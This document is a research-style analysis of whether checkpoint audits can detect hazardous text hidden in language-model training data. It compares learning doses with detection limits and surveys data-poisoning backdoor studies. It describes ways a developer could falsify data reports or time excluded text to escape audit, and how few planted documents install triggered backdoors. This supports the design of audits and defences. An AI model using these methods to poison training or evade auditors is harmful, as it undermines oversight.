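# How few hazardous documents a language model needs, and how few an audit of its training checkpoints can detect

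## The claim being checked and the two quantities compared

A large language model learns from a very large collection of text, which strongly affects what it can later recall or explain. Some developers therefore remove certain material before training, most often text on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, and publicly state that they have done so. In a training-data audit, an outside party such as a regulator, a foreign government or a hired firm tries to find out whether such a statement is true, using records and copies of the model that the developer saved during training.

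The value of a clean audit depends on how much hazardous text a model needs before it learns something that matters, and on the smallest amount of hidden text the audit would find. If the first amount is smaller than the second, a developer could pass the audit with a model that had learned the material the developer claims to have left out of the training data.

### Pretraining, from tokens to checkpoints

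Most of a language model's knowledge comes from pretraining, the first and usually the longest stage of its development. The training software splits text into tokens, which are common words or fragments of rarer ones, so "hypertension" may become two or three tokens. The model assigns a probability to each possible next token, and the software adjusts the model's weights (the millions or billions of numbers that determine its output) to make the token that actually followed more probable. A document is one item in the training collection, such as a web page, a journal article or a forum thread.

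The training software joins and cuts documents into sequences of equal length, groups the sequences into batches, and adjusts the weights once per batch. Each adjustment is one training step. *Pythia* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2023) gives exact figures for a family of open models built for research. Each batch held 1,024 sequences of 2,048 tokens, or about 2.1 million tokens. A full run took 143,000 steps and covered about 300 billion tokens. The researchers saved a copy of the weights, called a checkpoint, every 1,000 steps. A segment is the training between two successive checkpoints, so a Pythia run has 143 segments of about 2.1 billion tokens each.

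Loss measures how badly a model predicts a text. For a text of T tokens it is

loss = −(1/T) × Σ ln p(token | the tokens before it)

A token the model gave a probability of one half adds 0.69 to the sum, and a token with a probability of one in a hundred adds 4.6. A low loss means the model predicted the text well, perhaps because the text is banal or because the model trained on it. Memorization tests rely on the lower loss that comes from training on a text, and *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) found that this effect is strongest in the checkpoint saved right after the model trained on that text.

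### Why exclude text, and what the claim amounts to

Developers can also train a model to refuse to help with weapons, or try to remove the knowledge after pretraining. Refusal training leaves the knowledge in the model. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), researchers at the AI company Anthropic, point out in the post *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* that removal methods often miss some of the knowledge or damage other abilities. The problem is worse for open-weight models, because anyone can download them and train them further, and the developer cannot recall them. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models from scratch with and without text on dual-use biology, which has both medical and military uses. The filtered models withstood later attempts to teach them the missing material more than ten times as long as models with the best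 existing safeguards.

At least one large developer has made a claim of this kind about a released model. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company used its GPT-4o filters to remove harmful content, "especially around hazardous biosecurity knowledge", from the pretraining data of these two open-weight models. A companion OpenAI paper, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), adds that the company also cut several biology datasets by about half. An auditor would need to know which data were filtered and which were only reduced, because part of each reduced dataset remained in training.

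Some wordings of the claim are much easier to check than others. *Deep Ignorance* used a stricter filter that dropped every document containing two or more terms from a fixed list, 8.42% of the pretraining documents. An auditor with the list and the data can repeat that search and get a definite answer. Chen and colleagues used a classifier, a smaller model that scores each document for harmfulness, and removed everything above a threshold, so their auditor would need the classifier and the threshold as well as the data. The claim "The model has seen nothing about weapons biology" is harder still to check, because people will disagree about where the topic ends.

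Every filter also misses some hazardous documents. Those stay in the declared data, the training data that the developer reports to the auditor, and the auditor can search for them there with a better filter. If the developer also trained the model on undeclared data, which it did not report, the auditor has no file of that data to search.

Outsiders can currently check very little of this. The post accompanying EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance* noted that no developer who reported filtering had described the method or the amount removed. Stella Biderman, who worked on both that study and Pythia, told Fortune (2025) that companies keep pretraining details private because of competition and copyright concerns. The problem goes beyond filtering. In *From Claim to Check*, Chaudhury examined 61 public claims from 12 model developers and rated only 21% as directly verifiable from what the developers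 had released. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about safety and security claims in general. A serious check therefore needs an auditor with privileged access.

### What the auditor receives, and how it can be false

Choi and colleagues worked out what that access would consist of. The developer gives the auditor the training data in the order the model received it, the settings needed to repeat the training (including the optimizer, loss function and random seeds), and the series of checkpoints. This material includes trade secrets, which the auditor must keep confidential.

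With all this, the auditor could in principle repeat the whole run. Choi and colleagues reject this because a government that did it routinely would spend as much on computing as all the developers it audits combined. The repeat would not match exactly either, because small variations in hardware make two runs with identical data and settings end in slightly different weights. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) also proposes re-running only part of the declared work, in a data centre that both sides trust. An affordable audit therefore has to check only a sample of the run, so it can miss things.

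A developer's report of its data can be false in three ways. Suppose the developer declares that one segment consisted of a million medical abstracts.

- In data addition, the developer trained on the million abstracts and on 250 other documents that the report leaves out.
- In data subtraction, the developer trained on only 999,750 of the abstracts and declared the full million anyway.
- In substitution, the developer left out 250 abstracts and put 250 undeclared documents in their place, so that the total comes out right.

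Addition violates an exclusion claim, but subtraction alone does not, because a model cannot learn hazardous material from abstracts it never processed. Subtraction matters more when a developer claims to have carried out required safety training, or a longer run than it actually did. In an exclusion audit, it matters mainly when combined with addition to make a substitution. Choi and colleagues note that extra data tends to make the weights move further than usual within a segment, and that dropping an equal amount of declared data would mask this.

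For a missing abstract, the auditor has the text and can measure whether the model's loss on it fell when the report implies it should have, but for an added document there is no text to measure. As Liu and Sharma (2026) point out in *Training Witnesses*, a normal pattern of memorization on the declared data therefore does not rule out undeclared data. They treat whether a text was used and whether it was left out as separate queries, and an exclusion claim needs an answer to the second for every hazardous text at once. An auditor can partly get around this by supplying candidate texts. The tests in *A Statistical Framework for Training Data Auditing of Large Language Models* (2026) work this way, whether on single documents, on whole collections, or to search a collection for suspicious members.

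A developer could also report false checkpoints, for example by splicing two training runs together. For an exclusion claim, this amounts to adding data on a large scale, because the model from the second run keeps everything it learned before the splice.

### Required dose and detection limit

The required dose is the number of documents or exposures after which a model reliably shows a given fact, behaviour or skill. An exposure is one occurrence of a fact or pattern in the training text. The number of exposures can be much larger than the number of documents. A review article on an invented drug might give its correct dosage six times, so one document would contain six exposures. A model may also train on the same document more than once. Biderman and colleagues, for example, trained one set of Pythia models for about one and a half passes over a shorter, deduplicated collection.

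"Reliably" also needs a criterion. A model that gives the invented drug's dosage in one answer out of five has learned something, but probably not enough for anyone to depend on. The required number of documents should not be expected to be the same for everything a model might learn. Recalling one dosage requires learning much less than pharmacology does, and a backdoor, a behaviour that a model shows only when a particular trigger phrase appears in its input, is a different kind of thing to learn.

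The detection limit is the smallest amount of undeclared data that a check finds with a stated probability, called its power, at a stated false-positive rate. The false-positive rate is how often the check raises an alarm over an honest report. Neither figure means much alone, since a check that always raised an alarm would have 100% power but also a 100% false-positive rate.

An example with invented numbers shows how they interact. Take a check that produces one number per segment, say the distance between the reported checkpoint and the one the auditor gets by repeating that segment. Hardware noise makes this number vary even for honest segments. Let it follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ, and let every 100 undeclared documents in a segment raise it by one σ. The auditor now needs a threshold above which a segment counts as suspicious. At 1.64σ above the honest average, 5% of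 honest segments cross it, so the false-positive rate is 5%. A segment with 250 undeclared documents sits 2.5σ higher than an honest one and crosses the threshold 80% of the time, which is the power against 250 documents. To reach 95% power the shift has to be 3.29σ, so the detection limit is about 330 documents. In general,

detection limit = (z₁ + z₂) × σ / b

where z₁ is the threshold in standard deviations, z₂ is the further margin that the desired power demands (1.64 for 95%), and b is the shift that one undeclared document causes.

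| False alarms the auditor accepts | Threshold | Power against 250 documents | Detection limit at 95% power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% of honest segments | 1.64σ | 80% | about 330 documents |
| 1% of honest segments | 2.33σ | 57% | about 400 documents |
| 5% of honest runs, with all 143 segments checked | 3.38σ | 19% | about 500 documents |

The last row is the realistic one. An auditor who tested every segment of a Pythia-sized run at the 5% level would accuse an honest developer about seven times per run. Avoiding these false accusations requires a stricter threshold, which raises the detection limit by half even though the check and the data are the same. Less noise or a stronger signal per document would lower the limit.

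Choi and colleagues build both error rates into their definition of a sound protocol. The protocol must accept an honest report with probability at least 1 − δ₁, which caps the false positive rate at δ₁, and reject a false one with probability at least 1 − δ₂, which sets the minimum power. Both δs are small. The definition covers any false report, however slight the falsehood. They concede that no practical check can meet it, because one that uses much less compute than the original training will almost certainly miss a report that is wrong about only a few data points. The detection limit is the smallest number of wrong data points that such a check can reliably detect.

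### One unit for both quantities

Researchers who study doses tend to report a number of documents, while those who study audits tend to report a share. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) report as their main result, in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, that 250 documents were enough to install a backdoor in models of every size they tried. Choi and colleagues define success for an audit of disallowed data in terms of whether the developer added some multiple k of the declared amount.

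The two quantities can be compared by counting tokens. The planted documents in the study by Souly and colleagues averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contain 420,000 tokens. The share this represents depends on the total it is divided by.

| 420,000 tokens as a share of | Size | Share |
|---|---|---|
| one Pythia batch | 2.1 million tokens | 20% |
| one Pythia segment | 2.1 billion tokens | 0.02% |
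| the smallest model's standard run in Souly and colleagues (600 million parameters) | 12 billion tokens | 0.0035% |
| the largest model's run in Souly and colleagues (13 billion parameters) | 260 billion tokens | 0.00016% |
| a whole Pythia run | 300 billion tokens | 0.00014% |

All five rows describe the same text, which looks negligible as a share of a run and impossible to overlook as a share of a batch. Percentages can also make an audit sound more sensitive than it is. An audit that could find any 1% addition to a Pythia segment would have a threshold of about 21 million tokens, or some 12,500 documents of that average length, fifty times the number that installed the backdoor.

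If a check responds to the undeclared share of a segment, the smallest number of undeclared documents it can detect grows as developers put more text between checkpoints. If the number of hazardous documents a model needs is fixed, the gap between the two numbers widens as training runs grow. Saving checkpoints more often would narrow the gap, but it would take more storage and create more segments to check.

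The common unit is therefore the token, and a document counts as 1,680 tokens, or roughly 1,250 words of ordinary English. This convention can mislead for short texts. For example, 250 one-paragraph notes on the invented drug might total 25,000 tokens but still expose the model to its dosage 250 times. Single facts require a count of exposures as well as tokens, because the model learns from exposures, while most checks on weights respond to something closer to the token count.

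If we measure both quantities in tokens, we can compare the dose a model needs to learn a fact, a backdoor or a whole field of knowledge with the detection limit of each check an auditor might run. The question is which kinds of learning require a dose below the detection limit.

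## How many exposures teach a model a fact

Researchers can most directly measure how many exposures a model needs when it is learning a single fact. They invent a fact, put it into the training text a known number of times, and test the model on it. Published estimates still range from 16 to about 1,000 exposures, partly because the models differ and partly because the tests require different kinds of knowledge.

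### Gain, fading and accumulation

Chang, Park and colleagues (2024), in *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, tracked how a model learned invented facts, one training step at a time. They used OLMo, an open model whose developers have released intermediate checkpoints and the exact order of the training data, so outsiders can resume training from the middle of a run. They used GPT-4 to write 120 encyclopedia-style passages about nonexistent things, such as the fortieth government of Mars, and inserted them into ordinary training batches of about 4 million tokens. Forty passages appeared ten times in identical wording, 100 steps apart. Another forty appeared on the same schedule but were reworded each time, and the last forty appeared only once. After each step, the researchers measured the probability the model assigned to the last few words of test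 sentences about the passages.

That probability jumped when a batch contained the passage. It kept rising for several steps because the optimizer, the procedure that adjusts the weights, carries part of each adjustment forward. It then fell as the model trained on other text, but small gains remained and added up over repeated exposures.

The number of exposures needed depends on how much of each exposure's gain remains when the next one comes. To take invented numbers, suppose a model gives the correct dosage of a fictional drug a probability of one in a thousand (natural log −6.9), and we call the fact learned when the probability reaches one half (−0.7). The log probability then has to rise by 6.2. That takes about 62 exposures if each leaves a lasting gain of 0.1, and about 310 if each leaves 0.02. Real gains are less even. In the OLMo experiments, the first encounter raised the probability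 more than later ones did.

The fading followed a regular curve. If R(t) is the fraction of the gain that remains t steps after the last peak, then between two moments t₁ and t₂

R(t₁) − R(t₂) ≈ a × log(t₂ / t₁)

where a is a constant that the researchers fitted for each condition. Only the ratio of the two times counts, so a model loses as much of the gain between step 10 and step 100 as between step 100 and step 1,000. For the 7-billion-parameter OLMo in the middle of its training, a was 0.25 for passages repeated word for word and 0.21 for reworded ones. Identical copies produced the larger jump at each encounter but faded faster, and by step 2,000 both kinds had raised the probability by a similar amount.

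If a model loses everything it gained from one exposure to a fact before it sees the fact again, nothing accumulates. Chang and colleagues call the longest interval between exposures that still allows accumulation the learnability threshold, and suggest that a model never learns a rarer fact, however long training lasts. They estimated the threshold by extending the fitted curve beyond the 1,500 further training steps they ran, so its exact position is uncertain. The threshold also depends on the training settings. When they cut the batch size by a factor of 16, each exposure produced a larger gain, but the estimated time until the gain disappeared was dozens of times shorter.

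The gain per exposure was clearly larger at 7 billion parameters than at 1 billion. Checkpoints that had already processed about 170 billion, 500 billion and 1.5 trillion tokens gained roughly the same amount from a new passage. A document late in a run therefore teaches about as much as the same document early on, but the model has less time to forget it.

### Wording, meaning and combined facts

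The same experiment distinguished three senses of "knowing" a passage, using 15 test sentences per passage. Five repeated sentences from the passage exactly, to test memory for wording, and five paraphrased those sentences, to test memory for meaning. The last five required the model to combine facts from different parts of the passage, for example to name the pact that resulted from the Martian government's diplomacy with the moons of Jupiter.

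Each exposure improved the model's recall of wording most and its ability to combine facts least. When the passages varied in wording, the gap between recall of wording and recall of meaning almost disappeared. The ability to combine facts faded more slowly in most conditions, though (in mid-training a was 0.20 for identical copies and 0.15 for reworded ones).

This matters for an exclusion claim because someone who wants to misuse a model needs the meaning of a hazardous text, and often several facts from it together, more than its exact sentences. A required dose estimated from word-for-word recall may be too low for learning that meaning. But the tests with those sentences measured changes in probability after at most ten exposures, so they cannot show when a model starts to answer correctly. Finding that point requires a dose curve, which plots accuracy against the number of exposures.

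### A dose curve for invented facts

*Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge* (Gaber, Dolev and colleagues, 2026) provides a recent dose curve, although it studies a different problem, the tendency of models to learn a fact in one language and fail to use it in another. To control the number of exposures to each fact, the researchers generated 2,048 facts, such as that Arqous is a spice extracted from celery stalks. For each fact they produced 200 to 300 short texts per language, averaging about 20 tokens, in styles such as advertisements, forum replies and news items. They then trained models of 360 million parameters from scratch, mixing in these texts at different rates, and tested each fact with five multiple-choice questions that never appeared in the training text.

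Without any exposures, the models answered at around chance level. Accuracy rose fastest up to about 300 exposures and levelled off near 1,000. In English, it rose from 34%, a little above the 25% expected from guessing among four options, to 96%. The English curve was roughly logarithmic, so going from 20 exposures to 40 helped about as much as going from 100 to 200.

At 20 tokens each, 300 exposures come to 6,000 tokens and 1,000 exposures to 20,000, or about four and twelve standard documents of 1,680 tokens. The larger dose is less than 0.0003% of the 7.2 billion tokens in one of these runs. However, twelve long documents repeating the fact might not work equally well. The exposures in this study varied in wording and came at random points throughout the run, about one every 15 steps at a dose of 300, and the study did not test a dose packed into a few documents.

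The curve has some weaknesses. Each configuration is a single training run, because repeating them all would have cost too much. Random mixing also made low exposure counts imprecise, so a target of 20 gave an average of 20.6 with a standard deviation of 5. When Gaber and colleagues built a second set of facts around common human names, accuracy started at 60% and levelled off at about 87%. They suspect that text about real people with the same names contaminated the test, or that the generated questions were poorer. The height of the plateau therefore depends on the questions as well as the model.

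Other studies support the general pattern, though. Gaber and colleagues cite a 2025 paper from Allen-Zhu and Li's *Physics of Language Models* series, which reported that 1,000 exposures gave near-perfect memorization in fully synthetic text with a fixed document structure. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) followed real facts through the checkpoints of a multilingual model and found that whether the model learned a fact in a given language depended mainly on how often the fact appeared in that language.

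### Whole texts inserted up to 256 times

Larger models need far fewer exposures on some tests. In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) trained open models of 1 billion and 8 billion parameters on 100 billion or 500 billion tokens of web text. They inserted book passages, invented biographies, chat logs and questions from standard AI tests, and randomly assigned each text to appear 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times. To keep the counts accurate, they first removed 7,540 web documents that overlapped with the inserted texts, and dropped short test questions that already occurred in the web text. Each biography stated details such as a person's birthplace, university and occupation once, so one copy is one exposure to each detail.

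After only 16 copies of a biography, the 8-billion-parameter model trained on 100 billion tokens supplied or picked a missing detail with close to 100% accuracy when the prompt contained the rest of the biography. Accuracy fell significantly when the prompt gave only the person's name, and it also varied between details of the same biography. The model could complete a person's long random identification code when the prompt included all the text before it, but it produced a generic statement when given only the name.

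The run had 48,000 steps, so the 16 copies came up on average once every 3,000 steps. If there is a learnability threshold for this sort of recall in a model of this size, it is probably more than 3,000 steps between copies. If an auditor had checkpoints every 1,000 steps, as in Pythia, most segments between checkpoints would contain no copy of the biography, and hardly any would contain more than one.

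On nearly all tests, recall rose more slowly with the number of copies in the models trained on 500 billion tokens than in those trained on 100 billion. Wei and colleagues conclude that the frequency of a text relative to the whole corpus determines how well a model memorizes it. Souly and colleagues, by contrast, needed a nearly constant number of documents for a backdoor as the corpus grew. Part of the difference may come from model size, since Souly and colleagues enlarged the model together with its training data, and in *Hubble* the larger model memorized texts from fewer copies than the smaller one. The experiments on facts do not show whether the effect of a larger model outweighs that of a larger corpus at the scale of commercial models.

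Recall also depended on when the texts appeared in training. In further runs with the 1-billion-parameter model, the researchers inserted all the texts during one quarter of training. The final model showed no memory of texts inserted in the first quarter, even those with 256 copies, but when the texts came in the last quarter it recalled more than a model that had received them throughout. Checkpoints saved every 2,000 steps showed recall rising as the copies arrived, peaking after the last one, and then declining. A developer could therefore train on supposedly excluded text early in a run and still end up with a model that shows no memory of it. An auditor who tested only the final model would miss the breach, while a checkpoint from the right period could reveal it.

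### Why the counts disagree

| Study | Model | What the test required | Exposures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wei and colleagues | 8 billion parameters, 100 billion tokens | Lower average loss on a Wikipedia passage | Difference visible at 4 |
| Wei and colleagues | 8 billion parameters, 100 billion tokens | Continuing a Wikipedia passage word for word | Difference visible at 16 |
| Wei and colleagues | 8 billion parameters, 100 billion tokens | Filling in one detail of a biography, with the rest in the prompt | Close to 100% accuracy at 16 |
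| Gaber and colleagues | 360 million parameters, 7.2 billion tokens | Answering a multiple-choice question in new wording | Steep rise to about 300, level near 1,000 |

The exposures in *Hubble* were sparser, which should, if anything, have made learning harder, so spacing cannot explain why 16 copies were enough there. The remaining differences are that the model was more than twenty times larger and that the test repeated the wording of the training text, which gave the model strong cues.

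Some studies count exposures differently and get much higher numbers than studies of invented facts do. *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (Kandpal and colleagues, 2022) used ordinary training text, in which nobody controls how often a fact appears. It estimated exposures from the number of documents that mention the people, places or things in a question, and found that models do badly when that number is low. Gaber and colleagues think the estimates may be higher because many documents name the thing without stating the fact. If 1,000 web pages mention the invented drug and only 50 give its dosage, the count is twenty times too high. An auditor who relied on such counts would overestimate how much hazardous text a model needs, and would put too much trust in a check with a poor detection limit.

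Rewording can raise or lower the number of exposures a model needs, depending on the test. Wei and colleagues trained two more models on biographies, wording every copy differently. When the prompt included the rest of the biography, the 8-billion-parameter model's accuracy at choosing the missing detail fell from 100% to 89%. But when the prompt contained only the person's name, the model trained on reworded biographies did better than the one trained on identical copies, at least at the higher numbers of copies. Varied wording seems to help a model associate the fact more with the person than with one particular sentence. The 1-billion-parameter model did not benefit in the same way, and after training it on reworded text, the researchers could not get it to write out the details.

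By contrast, models trained on reworded questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, answered the original questions no better than by guessing. They may still have learned something. The 8-billion-parameter model trained on the same amount of ordinary text scores only 28% on MMLU, where guessing gives 25%, so it may have been unable to use the multiple-choice format, whatever it knew. Format also affected results elsewhere in *Hubble*. For one set of common-sense puzzles, the more often the models had trained on a puzzle in multiple-choice form, the worse they did on the same puzzle written as a sentence with a gap to fill.

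Whether a test detects what a model has learned can also depend on the direction of the question. Wei and colleagues inserted chats under invented usernames, then tested whether models could match the usernames to descriptions of the people, which never appeared in training. Given a username and ten descriptions, models did little better than chance. Given a description and ten usernames, the best model picked the right username 34% of the time after 64 copies of the chat, compared with 10% by chance. A model may therefore have learned more than a failed test shows, and may need fewer copies to learn a fact than the test suggests.

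Finally, seeing a fact in one language may do little to help a model answer questions about it in another. In an English–Arabic model with 360 million parameters, Gaber and colleagues estimated that, for answering questions in one language, an exposure in the other was worth 0.9% of an exposure in the same language, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero. At 7 billion parameters, the figure was 5.9%. These models are small by current standards, and Gaber and colleagues cite earlier work that found the gap between languages narrowing with size. Still, an auditor cannot simply add up exposures across languages to get the dose for one of them.

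### What a single exposure can do

One exposure has a measurable effect. When OLMo was trained on invented passages, the first exposure produced the largest single gain, although most of it faded with further training. In *Hubble*, the models trained on 100 billion tokens became more accurate on three standard tests after training on the questions and answers just once.

In two of those tests, HellaSwag and PIQA, the model chooses between a few everyday scenarios, and a small shift in probability can turn a wrong choice into a right one. In the third, PopQA, the model has to write the answer itself, but the questions are about real people and things, and the web text probably contained other information about them. In these tests, the single copy probably either changed a choice that was already close or added to the model's existing exposures.

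The evidence for facts that are entirely new to the model is much weaker. *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (2022) tested how much text models would reproduce word for word after processing it between 2 and 900 times. The share they reproduced rose steadily with the logarithm of the number of copies, and was small but not zero for text that had appeared only a few times. In *Hubble*, word-for-word continuation of the Wikipedia passages first became detectable at 16 copies, and even membership inference barely did better than guessing on texts that had appeared once.

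One mention of an unfamiliar fact is therefore very unlikely to teach a model to state it reliably from a bare question. But a single document can mention the fact several times, and a model has little time to forget what it sees just before training ends. The largest model in any of these experiments had 8 billion parameters. Commercial models are often much larger, which should reduce the number of exposures needed, but they also train on far more text, which should increase it. Llama 3, for example, trained on about 15 trillion tokens, thirty times as many as the longest *Hubble* run. No controlled experiment here reaches that scale, so an auditor can take 16 exposures as a plausible low value for cued recall of a single fact, and expect several hundred to be necessary only for small models or harder questions.

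## How few documents install a triggered behaviour

A backdoor can take far less text than a percentage would suggest. Earlier researchers in data poisoning, the study of attacks that plant text in training data, mostly measured the planted text as a percentage of the whole. Zhang and colleagues (2024), for example, planted 0.1% of the training text. In a run of 260 billion tokens, that would be 260 million tokens, or about 155,000 documents of the standard length. Souly and colleagues needed only 250 documents. If that number also held for hazardous knowledge, an audit would have to be about 600 times more sensitive than the 0.1% figure implies. Whether it holds depends on what Souly and colleagues' models learned.

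### Seventy-two models and a measure of gibberish

The researchers, from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities, trained models of 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. Each model received about 20 tokens per parameter, the ratio that Hoffmann and colleagues (2022) found to make the best use of a fixed amount of computing. The smallest model therefore processed 12 billion tokens and the largest 260 billion. The researchers also trained the two smaller models on half and double the usual amount, so the shortest run had 6 billion tokens. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 planted documents at random positions into the training data for each of these eight combinations of model size and data amount, and trained each version with three random seeds, for a total of 72 models.

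Each planted document contained ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then several hundred random tokens. The documents were meant to teach the model to write gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise. Souly and colleagues chose this behaviour because they could measure it in any checkpoint during pretraining, whereas many other backdoors can be measured only after further training.

Their measure was perplexity, which follows directly from the loss:

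perplexity = e^loss

Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model is choosing between, so a model that gives every token in a text a probability of one in a hundred has a perplexity of 100. The researchers had each model continue 300 ordinary excerpts, with and without the trigger at the end, and compared the average perplexity of the continuations. A rise of more than 50 with the trigger meant the text was visibly degraded.

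The backdoor failed in every model with 100 planted documents but worked at every model size with 250, where the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200 by the end of training. If success had depended on the planted documents' share of the training text, the largest model would have needed about 5,400 of them to match the smallest.

The results were near-constant across model sizes, with some differences. In the curves Anthropic published with its account of the study, the smallest model responded latest and most weakly to 250 documents, with a final rise of about 240, compared with 400 to 500 for the two largest. With 500 documents, the models' responses were hard to tell apart. In the 7-billion and 13-billion models, the effect began after roughly 100 to 125 planted documents, whether the run contained 250 or 500 in total.

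The larger models were trained on more data, so their greater efficiency at learning might have offset the dilution of the planted documents by ordinary text. The runs at half and double length separate the two effects by changing the amount of data while keeping the model the same size. In these runs, the rise in triggered behaviour again came after a similar number of planted documents. But they cover only a fourfold range of data, and the constancy across the full range still depends on models growing with their data, as they normally do.

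In the largest run, the 250 planted documents amount to one per billion tokens, which is awkward for an auditor. If its segments were as long as Pythia's, each would contain about two of these documents, or some 3,400 of 2.1 billion tokens.

### What moves the count

To use less compute, Souly and colleagues also resumed training an existing Pythia model with 6.9 billion parameters and taught it a different behaviour, switching from English to German after a trigger. They measured the share of triggered continuations in which the model switched. As controls, they checked that the model stayed in English without the trigger and after similar phrases.

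They varied the planted share of the training data from 0.1% to 5% by changing both how many sequences in a batch contained the trigger and how often such batches came up. Runs that had processed the same number of planted sequences had similar success rates, even though the low-share runs had processed much more ordinary text along the way. The position in training made little difference either. Checkpoints from steps 35,000, 71,000 and 142,000 all learned the behaviour after about four batches made up entirely of planted text, when the researchers held the learning rate constant. (The learning rate sets how far each training step moves the weights.)

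The model needed more planted sequences when they filled 50% of a batch than when they filled 10%. The researchers hypothesize that a model has to take a certain number of successive gradient steps (adjustments of its weights) on planted text. A hundred planted sequences contribute to only one step if they are all in the same batch, but to a hundred steps if each is in a different batch. The researchers leave this for further investigation, and they expect the effect to be absent in realistic attacks, where planted text is too sparse to fill much of any batch.

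The experiment with whole batches gives an idea of how large the effect can be. Four Pythia batches hold 4,096 sequences, about sixteen times the 250 documents that were enough for gibberish when scattered. The ratio is only rough because the behaviours and models differ, but a document count means little without the number of training steps the documents were spread over. This also affects comparisons based on length. Anthropic points out that an attacker who could get one web page into the data could always make the page bigger. If the gradient-step hypothesis is right, one very long page should do less than the same text split across many documents, but none of these experiments tested that.

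The learning rate also changes the count. In experiments with OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo, raising the learning-rate setting from 1 to 16 cut the number of planted examples needed for 80% success from 90 to 20. Auditors receive the learning rate among the declared settings, so they can at least tell when in a run a few planted examples would have had the greatest effect.

### The same pattern in fine-tuning

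Souly and colleagues found the same dependence on absolute numbers in fine-tuning, the shorter training that turns a pretrained model into an assistant. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5-turbo through OpenAI's public interface on 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 questions and answers, a few of which had a trigger in the question and a German answer. At all three sizes, the model passed 80% success at between 50 and 90 planted examples, which is 5% to 9% of the smallest dataset and less than 0.1% of the largest. The batch size was one, so each planted example had its own gradient step, which fits the hypothesis. The evidence is weaker for the largest dataset, where cost limited most settings to a single run.

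They also fitted a formula to these results. With n examples in the dataset and β planted ones, the success rate is approximately

success = (2 / n)^(0.9^β)

Solving the formula for 80% success gives about 32 planted examples at n = 1,000 and about 37 at n = 100,000. Both are lower than the counts Souly and colleagues report from their runs, so the formula is a better guide to the trend than to exact counts. Under the formula, a hundredfold increase in clean data raises the number of planted examples needed by about five. The researchers warn that other formulas would fit about as well.

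The researchers also fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed the request. The number of planted examples again mattered much more than the amount of clean data. GPT-3.5-turbo needed more planted examples than Llama did, and the researchers could not establish why because OpenAI does not publish the details of its fine-tuning service.

### How long a backdoor lasts

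Whether a backdoor remains in the released model depends on later training. Souly and colleagues trained Pythia on five batches of planted text near the end of its pretraining, then finished on ordinary text. Over the remaining 995 steps, the backdoor's success rate fell slowly, roughly with the logarithm of the number of steps, which is also how invented facts faded in OLMo. In other runs, the rate of decay varied with how they mixed in the planted text, but they compared only three mixtures and drew no conclusions.

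Standard tests would not have exposed the backdoor, because the model's scores on eight common benchmarks were within one percentage point of a clean copy's. Right after the planted batches, the model sometimes also switched to German after phrases that only resembled the trigger, but this largely stopped as training on clean text continued. An auditor who does not know the trigger is therefore somewhat more likely to find the behaviour by chance in a checkpoint saved soon after the planted text than in the finished model.

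Training aimed at the behaviour itself removed it much faster. The researchers imitated safety training by fine-tuning the models to answer German questions in English. In Pythia, the backdoor's success rate dropped almost to zero. In GPT-3.5-turbo, 100 such examples brought it below 30% but did not eliminate it. These conditions were close to ideal for removing the backdoor, because the researchers knew what it did and could train directly against it.

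Results from 2026 on less targeted training conflict. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026), clean preference training, in which a model learns to favour the better of two answers, deactivated a backdoor installed during fine-tuning. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, planted their backdoor during pretraining, and preference training barely changed it. In their largest model, the better of two triggers worked on 92.0% of test prompts before preference training and 91.3% after. The results may differ because the researchers planted the backdoors at different stages, or because safety preferences have little to do with which command a model issues on a computer.

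The same experiments show one reason an auditor should not rely on testing pretraining checkpoints for bad behaviour. With the other trigger, the largest model's success rate rose from 0.4% at the end of pretraining to 13.1% after fine-tuning on clean data. The pretrained model had not yet learned the format it would later use to give commands, so a test at that point would have found almost nothing.

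### More complex behaviours and larger doses

Souly and colleagues say they studied a narrow subset of backdoors, and they leave open "whether data requirements scale with the complexity of the behaviour to be learned". Anthropic says it does not know how far the trend will hold for larger models, or for behaviours such as writing flawed code or bypassing safety guardrails, which earlier work found harder to install than gibberish.

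Hu and colleagues, two of whom worked on the earlier study, provide some of the missing evidence. They trained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters from scratch with planted documents, then trained them further on clean data to work as agents, which operate a computer by issuing commands. The backdoor was meant to make the agent issue one fixed, unwanted command. The researchers ran the agent 32 times on each of about 1,000 test prompts and counted the attack as successful on a prompt if the command appeared at least once.

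In all five runs with 250 planted documents, the finished agents never issued the command. These documents averaged only about 200 tokens, so 250 of them came to 50,000 tokens, about an eighth of the 420,000 tokens that were enough to produce gibberish in the earlier result. The run with 2,500 documents is a closer comparison because it used 500,000 tokens, though it also had ten times as many exposures. In that run, the 4-billion-parameter agent issued the command at least once on 1.4% of prompts, and in only 0.07% of individual attempts.

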